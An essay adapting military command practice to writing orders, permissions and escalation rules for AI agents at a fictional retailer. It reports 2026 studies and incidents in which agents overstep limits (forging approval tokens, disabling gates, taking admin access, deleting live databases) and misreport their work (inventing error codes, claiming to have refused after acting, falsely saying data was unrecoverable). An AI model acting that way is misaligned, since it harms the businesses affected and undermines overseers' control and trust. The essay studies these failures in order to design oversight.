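At the Battle of Balaclava in 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander, Lord Raglan, saw from high ground that Russian troops seemed to be preparing to take away British guns they had captured on a nearby ridge. He ordered his cavalry to advance rapidly and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander, was in the valley below and could not see those guns. When he asked which ones Raglan meant, the officer who had brought the order reportedly waved an arm towards the far end of the valley, where a Russian battery stood. Lucan sent the Light Brigade to attack the battery, under fire from three sides. About 670 men charged and roughly 110 died.

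Raglan had stated a purpose, but only someone who could see what he saw would know which guns he meant. An earlier order had told the cavalry to recover the ridge, and he apparently expected Lucan to read the two together. A manager could make the same mistake by writing "stop selling the faulty heater" while looking at one product's page, when the agent's records show complaints about three heaters. The manager's order should give the product number and make sense to an agent that has not seen the earlier messages.

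At Gettysburg on 1 July 1863, Robert E. Lee gave Richard Ewell, one of his corps commanders, an order with a clear target. Confederate troops had driven Union forces through the town and onto Cemetery Hill. By Lee's later account, he told Ewell to take the hill "if he found it practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell's troops were tired and disorganised, and he did not attack. The Union army held the hill and won the battle two days later. Historians still disagree about whether an attack would have worked.

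The order left it unclear whether Lee or Ewell was deciding. Lee may have already decided to attack and wanted to hear only if it proved impossible, or he may have left Ewell to judge whether the attack was worth the risk. The order also conflicted with itself, because it told Ewell to avoid a general engagement, which an assault on the hill could easily have started. Telling agents to "Refund late parcels where appropriate, but keep costs down" has both faults. A better version would tell them to refund the delivery charge on any parcel more than three days late, and name the manager who decides whether to continue if the cost passes $10,000 in a day.

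Conflicting instructions may lead an agent to hide the conflict. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, rules that no reply could satisfy together. The model presented invented audit restrictions and error codes as fact and did not reveal the rule that was stopping it. A manager who received such a report would investigate the wrong problem.

### The parts of an order

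The US Army builds a mission order around the commander's intent, which usually covers the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state. The intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can easily remember. The purpose it states is broader than the reason for a single task. For example, a refund agent's task is to pay valid claims because customers are owed the money. The broader purpose might be that customers trust the retailer enough to order again, and knowing this helps the agent decide what to do when an honest customer has lost the receipt.

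An end state describes the conditions that should exist when an operation finishes. The retailer's operation never finishes, so it needs conditions to check regularly, such as no valid claim being more than two days old. The psychologist Gary Klein adds "antigoals", or outcomes to avoid. These matter because an agent can meet a target in an unwelcome way, such as clearing the backlog of claims by making the claim form harder to find.

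Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, regardless of which unit does them. Keeping heaters in stock until March is a key task because it involves the ordering, pricing and warehouse agents, so it should be listed with the key tasks rather than in one agent's instructions. The Army attaches a purpose to each key task so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails.

The commander also allocates resources. For agents, these include money, tools, data and the managers' time. Every approval gate in the order uses some of that time.

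According to Hepworth and colleagues, Australian doctrine includes constraints, limitations and assumptions in the intent. Assumptions are easy to leave out, but each one can supply a reporting trigger. If the stock plan assumes that a supplier delivers within ten days, the ordering agent should report when a delivery takes twelve.

Commanders can have their staff write much of an order, but the US Army does not let them delegate the intent, the mission statement or the list of information they need. Its manual quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who wrote the intention in his operation orders himself and left the rest to others. A manager could similarly have an agent draft the product lists and reporting formats. If the agent drafted its own purpose, it would be making a decision about goals, which the retailer has reserved for humans.

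### Critical information and decision points

US commanders list their *critical information requirements*, the facts they need in time to make particular decisions. Some are about the enemy and the surroundings, and others are about their own forces. The retailer's list might include whether couriers are on strike and how much cash is left for stock.

These requirements depend on planned *decision points*. Byerly's *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* defines a decision point as an event or place that requires a decision. It shows when the decision is due, but not what to decide. Suppose the retailer sells 50 sets of garden furniture a week. A new delivery takes six weeks, and the manager wants a week to decide whether to reorder, so the decision point comes when 350 sets remain. But if sales double, 350 sets will last only three and a half weeks, and the new stock will arrive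 too late. "Seven weeks of stock left at the current rate of sale" is a better trigger because it still works when demand changes.

Each intelligence requirement must relate to at least one decision point, according to NDU Press (2024). The same test is useful for any report a manager wants to request. If nothing the report could contain would change a decision, the agent can leave the information in the log.

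Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide for US military headquarters, recommends a template that lists each decision, the facts that call for it, the possible action, the risk and the urgency. It also warns against requiring reports about decisions the commander has already delegated, because the reports slow subordinates down and draw the commander back into their work. A manager who has delegated routine refunds should not ask for a message about each one.

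Some events should be reported even when they require no decision. The guide lists these as "wake-up criteria", separately from critical information. In its sample table, the commander and four other leaders are told about a death, but only one of the five is told about a minor firefight. The guide also recommends specifying who must receive a report, how soon, and whether an email is enough. At the retailer, an email sent at two in the morning about a data leak would meet a requirement to "inform the manager" but go unread until the manager woke up.

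The Army keeps its lists short, partly so staff can remember them. An agent could check 200 triggers, but two managers could not respond to them all. No list will cover every event, so the order also needs a rule for cases nobody foresaw.

### Permissions that change with circumstances

A fixed limit can become too loose or too strict as conditions change. The US Army's *FM 3-01* (2020) defines three settings that air-defence units use to deal with this. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on orders from higher command. Under *weapons tight*, the normal setting, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

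Tight and free settings differ in how they treat an unidentified aircraft. The same distinction can apply to refund claims. Suppose that out of 8,000 claims, 7,000 are clearly valid, 100 are clearly false and 900 are uncertain. Under a tight setting, agents pay 7,000 and send the rest for further checks. Under a free setting, they also pay the 900 uncertain claims, which at $38 each adds $34,200 in refunds paid without further checks. During a courier strike, most uncertain claims about late parcels are probably honest, so a free setting would make sense for those claims.

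Commanders can apply a setting to one type of aircraft, weapon or area for a set period. The retailer could likewise loosen the setting on refunds for late parcels until Friday while keeping it tight for broken electronics. A hold should still let agents act in the equivalent of self-defence, such as by taking down a page that is leaking customers' addresses.

The retailer also has to decide who can change the settings. In the separate system used for air-raid warnings, the US Army's *ATP 3-01.8* lets a local commander raise the warning level, with approval, but not lower it. The retailer could likewise let any agent tighten a setting but only a manager loosen one. An overcautious agent might then stop refunds for an afternoon, but that does less harm than an agent loosening its own limits.

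Air defence also has two commands to stop firing. After "cease fire", missiles already in flight may continue to their target. After "hold fire", the unit must stop those missiles from reaching the target if it can. A manager who tells an ordering agent to stop should likewise specify whether it should cancel the orders it has already sent.

### What software should enforce

Recent tests show why written limits are not enough. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. One task was to release software, but the release manager had not issued the required approval token, so the agent could finish only by creating a token or disabling the approval gate. Across all tasks and four models, agents broke a rule in 29.2% of runs. The rate doubled to 58.3% when the researchers told agents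 to see the task through and reminded them to continue if they tried to stop.

Most of the retailer's tasks can be done within the rules, so its agents should break them less often than the agents in the experiment did. But managers often write things like "don't stop until this is done", and the experiment suggests that such instructions lead to more violations. In further runs with three of the models, simulated people replied as the work went on. Agents broke a rule in 65.3% of runs when the person expressed trust and told them to carry on, and in 41.7% when the person asked why they were confident in their last action. When nobody was present, telling agents to note the basis for each decision reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, although it made no difference to one model. The retailer could easily add that instruction. It could also tell agents that stopping to report a conflict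 counts as doing the job, though the study did not test that wording.

Agents can also become less likely to obey prohibitions as a session gets longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on rules about what they must always do and what they must never do. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, yet it always included a required incident number. Three of the four models studied in this detail showed the pattern, and the fourth was almost unaffected. Restating the rules early enough restored compliance. Models may treat serious prohibitions, such as a ban on paying a stranger, differently from formatting rules. Still, a manager who sees the required reference number on every refund should not assume that the agent is also following the bans.

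*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found a related failure in seven models, where agents sometimes stopped following earlier safety limits after resuming a task. The failure rate reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5. Restating the limits and adding a fixed check before each action eliminated the failures seen on that model.

A spending cap should therefore sit in the payment system, where it applies even if the agent loses track of it. The cap should cover total spending across agents and over time. If five ordering agents each have a cap of $100,000 a day, the retailer has authorised $500,000 a day, whatever the manager intended. A refund cap should likewise cover the total of all payments to a customer.

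Withholding credentials is stronger still, because an agent can't misuse access that it doesn't have. Agents sometimes take more access than they need. In an internal case described by Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control before the automated check stopped it. A manager also shouldn't assume that a stated restriction is enforced. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because a misconfiguration gave models internet access, although they were told in their instructions that they had none.

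A few actions should stay blocked even when somebody asks for them. Anthropic's check has "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending company secrets outside, and companies can add their own. A user's request does not override these rules, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The retailer should make sure that no agent can do either. Because a model applies the rules and may misclassify an action, they are a weaker safeguard than withholding the credential the agent would need.

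Software can enforce a rule that depends on an amount, a date, an account or a named recipient. It can compare $640 with a limit of $500, but it can't reliably tell whether a customer is honest. Agents have to make that judgement, and the limit reduces the damage when they get it wrong.

### Giving agents reasons

Agents also have to apply the order to cases it does not mention, and knowing the reasons for it may help. The best evidence comes from training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmail. One model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

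The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations resembled the test much less but produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

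These results come from training, which changes the model itself, so they don't show that reasons have the same effect in an order, which the model only reads. The retailer can test this by giving the same unusual cases to copies of an agent, some with the reasons in their orders and some without. For example, one rule forbids cancelling orders with the small supplier that once rescued the retailer's Christmas season. An agent that knows the reason might also avoid paying that supplier late, which the rule doesn't cover.

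Explaining a rule can also weaken it. If an agent learns that the $500 refund cap exists to prevent fraud, it may decide that the cap doesn't apply to a customer it believes is honest. The retailer can still explain the cap, as long as the payment system enforces it.

### The retailer's order

In this example, Ruth Keller manages customers and prices, and Martin Boyle manages suppliers and systems. Jo Adeyemi, an engineer, reviews new code because neither manager can read it.

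*Purpose.* Customers receive what they paid for or get their money back, so that they order again, and the business earns a steady profit.

The end state for every evening is that no valid claim is more than two days old and every regular product has enough stock to last until its next delivery.

*Key tasks.* Keep heaters in stock until March, because people with cold homes can't wait. Tell the other agents about planned sales, releases and warehouse work, because these can disrupt their plans.

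*Avoid.* Do not reduce claims by making them harder to file, or sell stock at a loss to meet a target.

*Resources.* Agents may together spend $400,000 a day on stock.

*Settings.* Refunds are tight, except that refunds for late parcels are free until 18:00 on Friday. New software is on hold.

*Shortages.* Raise prices by no more than 10%, and sell no more than two of the product to each household.

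*Reports.* Phone Keller within 15 minutes about any injury or leak of customer data. Record the basis for each decision. If you can't finish within these limits, stop and explain why, which counts as doing the job.

| Reserved decision | Trigger | Who decides | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an exception to the refund policy | Ten similar claims outside the policy, or refunds to one customer above $500 in 30 days | Keller | Payment waits |
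| Close a customer's account | An agent proposes it, with evidence | Keller | Agents can't close accounts |
| Change what prices aim for, or the shortage rule | Demand for a product triples in a day and the rule doesn't fit | Keller | Prices stay within set ranges |
| Set or raise a season's spending on a product | Seven weeks of stock left, or 80% of the budget committed | Boyle | No orders beyond the season's total |
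| Place an order above $5,000 | An agent drafts one | Boyle | Order waits |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Any request | Boyle | Agents can't edit them |
| Add a source of forecasts | An agent proposes one | Boyle | Other sources stay blocked |
| Release new code | The code passes its tests | Adeyemi | Only Adeyemi can release it, but agents can restore the last version |
| Change agents' limits, tools or logs | Any request | Keller and Boyle together | Agents have no access |

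The $5,000 threshold is based partly on how much time the managers have. If 20 orders a day exceed it, reviewing them takes 100 minutes. Bank details take another 20 minutes and account closures 50, which leaves 70 minutes for everything else. If 40 orders a day exceeded it, these reviews would take 270 minutes, 30 more than the managers have, and Boyle would have to raise the threshold or find more time.

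### A brief-back

Before the order takes effect, the managers should ask each agent for a brief-back, because even trained officers often misread a commander's intent. In a study published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods gave company commanders an order that included their battalion commander's intent, then changed the situation. The company commanders' responses matched that intent in only 34% of cases.

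Keller asks the pricing agent what it would charge for a $12 torch during a week-long power cut. She asks for actual prices because a promise to limit rises to 10% would only repeat her words. The agent plans to charge $13.20 on the first day, $14.52 on the second and $23.38 by the seventh. It has read the limit as 10% a day. Keller meant 10% in total, but her wording allows either reading. She rewrites the rule as "no more than 10% above the price on the day before the shortage began", and Boyle sets the same ceiling in the pricing system.

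The agent's plan also counts each customer account as a household, so four people living together could buy eight torches. Keller had not thought of this, but she accepts it because matching addresses would take work and might stop neighbours in the same building from buying any.

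## When an agent should ask, announce or act, and what happens if nobody answers

A brief-back happens before the work starts, but many of the questions an agent should ask come up only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred essential facts in database tasks and let Claude Opus 4.6 ask a simulated person about them. The model asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written task. The retailer therefore also has to tell its agents what to do when a question comes up halfway through a job, possibly at night when nobody replies.

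### Three ways to handle a doubtful action

An agent can ask first and wait for a yes, as an approval gate requires. It can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless somebody stops it. Or it can act and report afterwards.

Asking first suits actions that can wait and that nobody can undo, such as changing a supplier's bank details. Acting first suits actions that are easy to reverse, and emergencies in which delay causes most of the harm, such as a page that is leaking customers' addresses. Announcing works for actions that leave a manager time to step in, such as a sale that starts on Monday.

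Whether an agent asks, announces or acts should depend on what the action changes, not on how long the job is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. A manager who had to approve every step would have received 96 requests that didn't matter, and might well have been approving them without reading by the time the message came up.

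Announcing an action in advance only works if somebody reads the announcement in time to stop it. Suppose Keller reviews orders from 9 to 11 in the morning and Boyle from 2 to 4 in the afternoon, either can stop an order, and agents announce orders at all hours. With an hour's notice, the managers could see only 25% of the orders, those announced during a session or in the hour before it. With twelve hours' notice they could see 79%, and they would need 17 hours' notice to see them all. If they catch 40% of the bad orders they review, as in the earlier table, they would stop 10% of all bad orders with an hour's notice, 32% with twelve hours' notice, and 40% with an approval gate.

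### The Army's rule for subordinates in doubt

The US Army strongly favours action. It expects disciplined initiative, which means that subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unforeseen or a much better opportunity has appeared. They must then adjust on their own responsibility and report when they can, so it is wrong for a subordinate to watch a plan fail and wait for new orders.

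Before acting, subordinates should ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. The main consideration is urgency. If there is time, subordinates try to tell the commander about the new situation and recommend a course of action, so the commander can consider how it affects other units. If they can't make contact, or a brief opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from their orders. When in doubt about whether to call or act, "subordinates should act, if they can do so within their commander's intent".

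In combat this makes sense, because an enemy uses the time an officer spends hesitating. The Army's field regulations of 1941 warned that superiors would judge inaction more harshly than a mistaken decision. A retailer has competitors and fraudsters, but most of its decisions can wait overnight without giving anyone much of an advantage.

The break-even rule shows when to wait for a review, because the cost of a review includes any losses from the delay. Suppose a fraud agent is 70% sure that a thief is using a customer's card, and the thief could spend $600 by morning. Waiting would lose $420 on average. If a wrongly blocked card costs $10 in apologies and lost goodwill, blocking it at once would lose only $3 on average, so the agent should act. Now suppose a supplier's email asks the retailer to send payments to a new bank account. By the earlier figures, reviewing such a request saves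 $120 on average, and waiting costs almost nothing if the next payment isn't due for a week, so the agent should ask.

The Army's rule also depends on subordinates understanding the intent, which the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study mostly failed to do. An agent that misunderstands the purpose of refunds will think it is acting within the retailer's intent when it isn't. "When in doubt, act" is therefore safest where software limits the damage, as with refunds under the cap.

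### Command by negation

The Army also tells subordinates to report, as far as possible, what they intend to do, and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. The US Navy calls this *command by negation*. A captain announces a planned action with the abbreviation UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed", and the superior needs to reply only to object.

The practice started on single ships, where a captain could keep track of a few officers. In the 1980s the Navy extended it to whole task forces. By then radar aircraft, undersea sensors and satellites were sending commanders more information than one person could handle, so the Navy delegated more, for the same reason that the retailer has to. Better communications also let captains keep commanders informed without waiting for orders.

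The practice has known weaknesses. A steady flow of reports tempts senior officers to interfere, and an action that makes sense to one ship's captain can escalate a crisis. For the retailer, attention is the bigger problem. A naval staff keeps watch day and night, while Keller and Boyle have four hours a day between them. If agents announced even 5% of their actions, the managers would receive 500 announcements a day and have 29 seconds for each, even if they did nothing else. Announcements should be rare enough that a manager can read them properly.

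### Microsoft's rule for models that get stuck

Microsoft has proposed a default that looks like the reverse of the Army's. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, released on 14 September, that aims to keep humans in meaningful control of advanced AI. The draft bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). It also ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027, so nobody knows how well models will follow it.

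The Army is mainly concerned with plans that no longer fit the situation, and Microsoft with rules that get in the way, but many instructions could be either a plan or a rule. Suppose an agent is told to ship power banks with a particular courier, which then goes on strike. The agent should switch couriers if a manager chose this one because it was cheapest last spring, but not if it is the only one permitted to carry lithium batteries. The agent can't tell from the instruction which reason applies, so the retailer needs to mark each instruction as part of the plan, which agents may change if it stops working, or as a limit, which they may not cross even if the task fails.

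Failing a task also does harm. Customers with valid claims wait, and if an agent cancels one delivery and then stops because it isn't allowed to book another, it leaves things worse than if it had never started. But managers can usually see a failed task, and it may show them that a rule is badly written. If the agent quietly works around the rule, they may not learn this until something worse happens. In an experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, agents broke rules twice as often when told to see the task through, which is another reason to prefer Microsoft's default for limits.

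For the plan itself, Microsoft's default would be far too cautious. The retailer uses agents to deal with problems like a late lorry or a mislabelled box without waking anyone. If they failed every task that didn't go as written, most of the work would go back to Keller and Boyle.

### How well agents know when to ask

Both defaults depend on an agent noticing that it has a problem, and tests from 2026 suggest that agents often don't.

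Trinh and colleagues gave four models 300 programming and database tasks, most with three to five gaps each. Each gap was a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction between instructions. When the models had all the information, they solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks and 67 to 85% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5 to 39% of the database tasks and 1 to 9% of the programming tasks.

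This collapse exaggerates the problem. An agent had to fill every gap to solve a task, and one with an independent 80% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill them all only 41% of the time. The researchers also chose gaps that nobody could fill by guessing. The share of gaps that the models asked about is a fairer measure, but it was still low, at 14 to 61% on database tasks and 24 to 36% on programming tasks. Only 26 to 57% of the models' questions, depending on the model and the type of task, were about a real gap.

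The two OpenAI models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did so more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one group of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. An automated check that reads the reasoning could prompt the agent to ask a question in some of those cases, but it couldn't help when the agent hasn't detected a problem.

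Training also seems to help models ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and gave it a penalty one third the size of the reward for useless ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Practice on database work also helped with programming. Newer models may already have had this kind of training, so a manager should test the model the retailer uses.

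In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. Each pair has a task the agent should do and a version with a single change, such as two records that now disagree, which means the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent must get both versions right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. Newer models have since replaced these, and each model tried each task only once.

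Models were no more careful when an action would change something than when a task only called for a report. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks involving such an action and 61.8% of the report tasks. When the problem came to light during the work, 74% of failures came after one of the agent's tools had already given it the warning. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold that much.

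The flight case suggests that an agent should finish its checks and ask its questions before the first step that nobody can undo. Software can help by blocking the cancellation until the agent has found a replacement seat.

Liu and colleagues also separated what agents did from what they told the user. In 17.8% of the cases where they should have held back, agents took no harmful action but never explained that they had stopped, so a manager might think the work was under way. In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have refused. The retailer should therefore check the payment system, not the agent's message, to see whether a payment went out.

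These tests leave out much of what an agent needs to ask well. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent interrupts people at a sensible time, or whether agents stay within their authority when one passes work to another. At the retailer, an agent can hold a question about a missing product code until Boyle's afternoon session, but it must ask about a recall sooner. The reporting triggers in the retailer's order cover the cases its managers foresaw. To see how agents handle the rest, the retailer would have to run its own test, perhaps with 40 tasks, half of them missing a fact that only a manager knows.

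### Agents that did not stop

In April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup, and the agent as the coding tool Cursor running on a Claude Opus model. Smith says the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. The details about the key are less certain than the deletion because Smith was writing on a community site for developers.

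An announcement would hardly have helped, because nobody can read a message, understand it and object in nine seconds. The company would have needed to keep the key out of the agent's reach, or store the backups where the key gave no access to them.

Three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed a developer's database, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data. Deleting a test database is normally harmless, so the agent probably saw no reason to ask. A rule that agents must ask when unsure can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the agent is confident it is right. Requiring human approval for the deletion could prevent it, as long as software triggers the request regardless of which system the agent thinks it is working on.

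An agent can also be wrong about whether anyone can undo its mistake. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, then told him he could not restore it, though he later did. The retailer should work out in advance which actions it can reverse, and test the recovery, instead of relying on an agent's opinion at the time.

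Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 incidents in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The count also can't give an accident rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Developers also find these problems before release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A newer model can evidently be worse than an older one at keeping to its task, so the retailer should repeat its tests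 whenever it changes models, even if the new one is better at everything else.

### Three decisions made against the clock

Military commanders have faced the same problem when a decision belonged to someone who could not, or might not, answer in time.

On 2 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British submarine *Conqueror* was following the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British carrier group, feared that the cruiser and an Argentine aircraft carrier would attack him from two sides, and that *Conqueror* would lose track of the cruiser if it crossed a shallow bank. But the cruiser was outside the zone where British submarines had permission to attack it, and *Conqueror* took its orders from a headquarters at Northwood, near London. Woodward ordered the submarine to attack anyway. In his memoir, *One Hundred Days* (1992), he says he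 knew he was exceeding his authority and expected the signal to force a quick decision from his superiors.

Staff at Northwood withdrew the order before *Conqueror* could act on it, and within hours ministers changed the rules. *Conqueror* sank the cruiser that afternoon, and 323 people died.

The decision stayed with ministers only because somebody at Northwood stopped Woodward's order in time. Letting agents get attention this way would be dangerous. An agent with an urgent question needs a permitted way to mark it as urgent and reach someone who can answer, so that it has less reason to start the action and hope someone notices.

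Facts can also change while people deliberate. When ministers approved the attack on the *Belgrano*, they did not know that the ship had turned back towards the mainland that morning. Its heading perhaps mattered less than critics of the sinking believed, since a ship can turn round again, but the reasons for an approval can easily stop applying while the approval still stands. If Boyle approves an order for 900 heaters because only 200 are in stock, and a delayed delivery of 700 arrives two hours later, the agent should ask again. Each approval should state the facts it depends on and when it expires.

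On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane was about to leave Cuba with photographs of Soviet positions. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces there, could not be found, so one of his deputies, Stepan Grechko, consulted another and ordered a missile battery to fire. The pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, died. Moscow had not approved the attack, and the Soviet defence minister told the officers that they had been hasty, because a settlement was taking shape.

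Grechko would have had a respectable defence under the US Army's rule. He had tried to contact his commander, the opportunity was about to pass, and protecting the missile sites was plainly part of his mission. He didn't know that Khrushchev now aimed to trade the missiles away rather than defend them. A subordinate can follow the intent he last heard and still do something his superiors badly want to avoid, and the risk is greatest when the act can't be undone. Pliyev needed a deputy who knew which decisions he could take over, but Grechko, who had the rank to give the order, apparently had no clear instructions on whether this decision was his.

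On the American side, President Kennedy and his advisers had considered in advance what to do if a U-2 was shot down, and expected to bomb the missile site responsible. Kennedy kept that decision for himself, but let his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, make it if Kennedy could not be reached and hostile action had clearly brought the plane down. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy was available and chose to wait. The arrangement named a deputy and stated when he could act, so nobody had to guess on the day who could order a strike.

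In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people nominally had the decision to fire but almost no time to make it. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

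On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were by then on standby, which was the last safeguard against the system firing. When the system reported a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare and not realising that this amounted to a decision to fire. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

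Automation made sense because a real ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. But people had effectively decided how the batteries would treat a doubtful target when they set the mode, trained the crews to trust it and sent a battery out without its equipment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units, so even a very unlikely error had many chances to occur. The retailer's agents have 10,000 chances a day to make an error. Where a manager would have only seconds to object, choosing the default beforehand and testing it is more honest than counting the manager as a safeguard.

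### Always, never and silence

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of who controls American nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off when they haven't. Feaver calls this the *always/never dilemma*, because most measures that serve one aim weaken the other. A lock that needs a code from the president makes unauthorised use much harder, but the weapon may be useless if an attack kills the president first. If commanders hold the codes, they can still respond, but one of them could start a war without an order.

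In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some US commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. In the 1960s, the military moved toward tighter control and began fitting more of the weapons with electronic locks.

The retailer can settle the dilemma separately for each action. Agents should always be able to block a stolen card, even if they sometimes block an honest customer. They should never release new code without Adeyemi's approval, even if that means a useful improvement waits until Monday. The retailer gets into trouble if it uses one setting for both actions.

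Treating silence as consent gives up "never", which is easy to overlook because the procedure still includes a request for approval. A manager who doesn't reply may have agreed, may be asleep, or may never have received the message. In the example of the large orders, one in 50 is wrong. With an hour's notice, managers see a quarter of the orders and catch 40% of the bad ones they see. If nobody objects, the chance that an order is wrong falls only from 2% to 1.8%. An explicit yes means a manager has looked at the order, but even that lowers the chance only to 1.2%.

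A rule that treats silence as approval is also easy to exploit. A fraudster who knows that the retailer pays a new bank account unless somebody objects within an hour will send a request at two on a Sunday morning. An agent can learn the same tactic without bad intentions if it can see from its log that requests sent at night go through more often.

Granting authority in advance can lead to the same action, but it differs because a person has already thought about the situation and decided. British prime ministers do this with a handwritten letter to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander is supposed to open the letter only if, in addition to the loss of contact, other checks suggest that nobody is left to give orders.

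When people authorize an agent in advance to act alone, the conditions should depend on facts the agent can't control. If an agent may act alone whenever a deadline is less than an hour away, it can get that freedom by asking late. In the army inquiry's version of Hentsch's instructions, his authority depended on facts he couldn't control.

For each kind of action, then, the retailer needs to name a deputy, set a time limit, and choose a safe state for the agent to leave things in if nobody replies. The deputy has to be able to judge the question. Keller can stand in for Boyle on supplier orders but not for Adeyemi on code, so the retailer pays an outside engineer to be on call.

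| Action | What the agent does | Who answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Asks | Boyle, then Keller | The old details stay, however long it takes |
| Close a customer's account | Asks | Keller, then Boyle after two days | The account stays open |
| Release new code | Asks | Adeyemi, then the on-call engineer | The old version stays |
| Order more than $5,000 of stock | Asks | Boyle, then Keller | No order, except under a rule Boyle has written in advance |
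| Start a sale within the set price range | Announces it 24 hours ahead | Either manager | The sale starts |
| Block a card that seems stolen | Acts and reports | Keller, at her next review | The card stays blocked, and the customer can pay another way |
| Take down a page that leaks addresses | Acts and phones | Keller, then Boyle after 15 minutes | The page stays down or the last working version returns |

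Stopping to wait for an answer is a good default only for jobs that the agent can safely leave half done. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may be in both databases and others in neither. The agent should finish the move or restore the original database, and the retailer has to choose which before the work starts.

Only one action in the table, starting a sale, can go ahead if nobody replies, and the managers can end a sale the next morning at little cost. Large orders are the hardest to settle because some can't wait. One evening in October, a supplier of Christmas lights emails that it will stop taking orders at midnight. The ordering agent asks to buy $40,000 of lights, but neither Boyle nor Keller answers.

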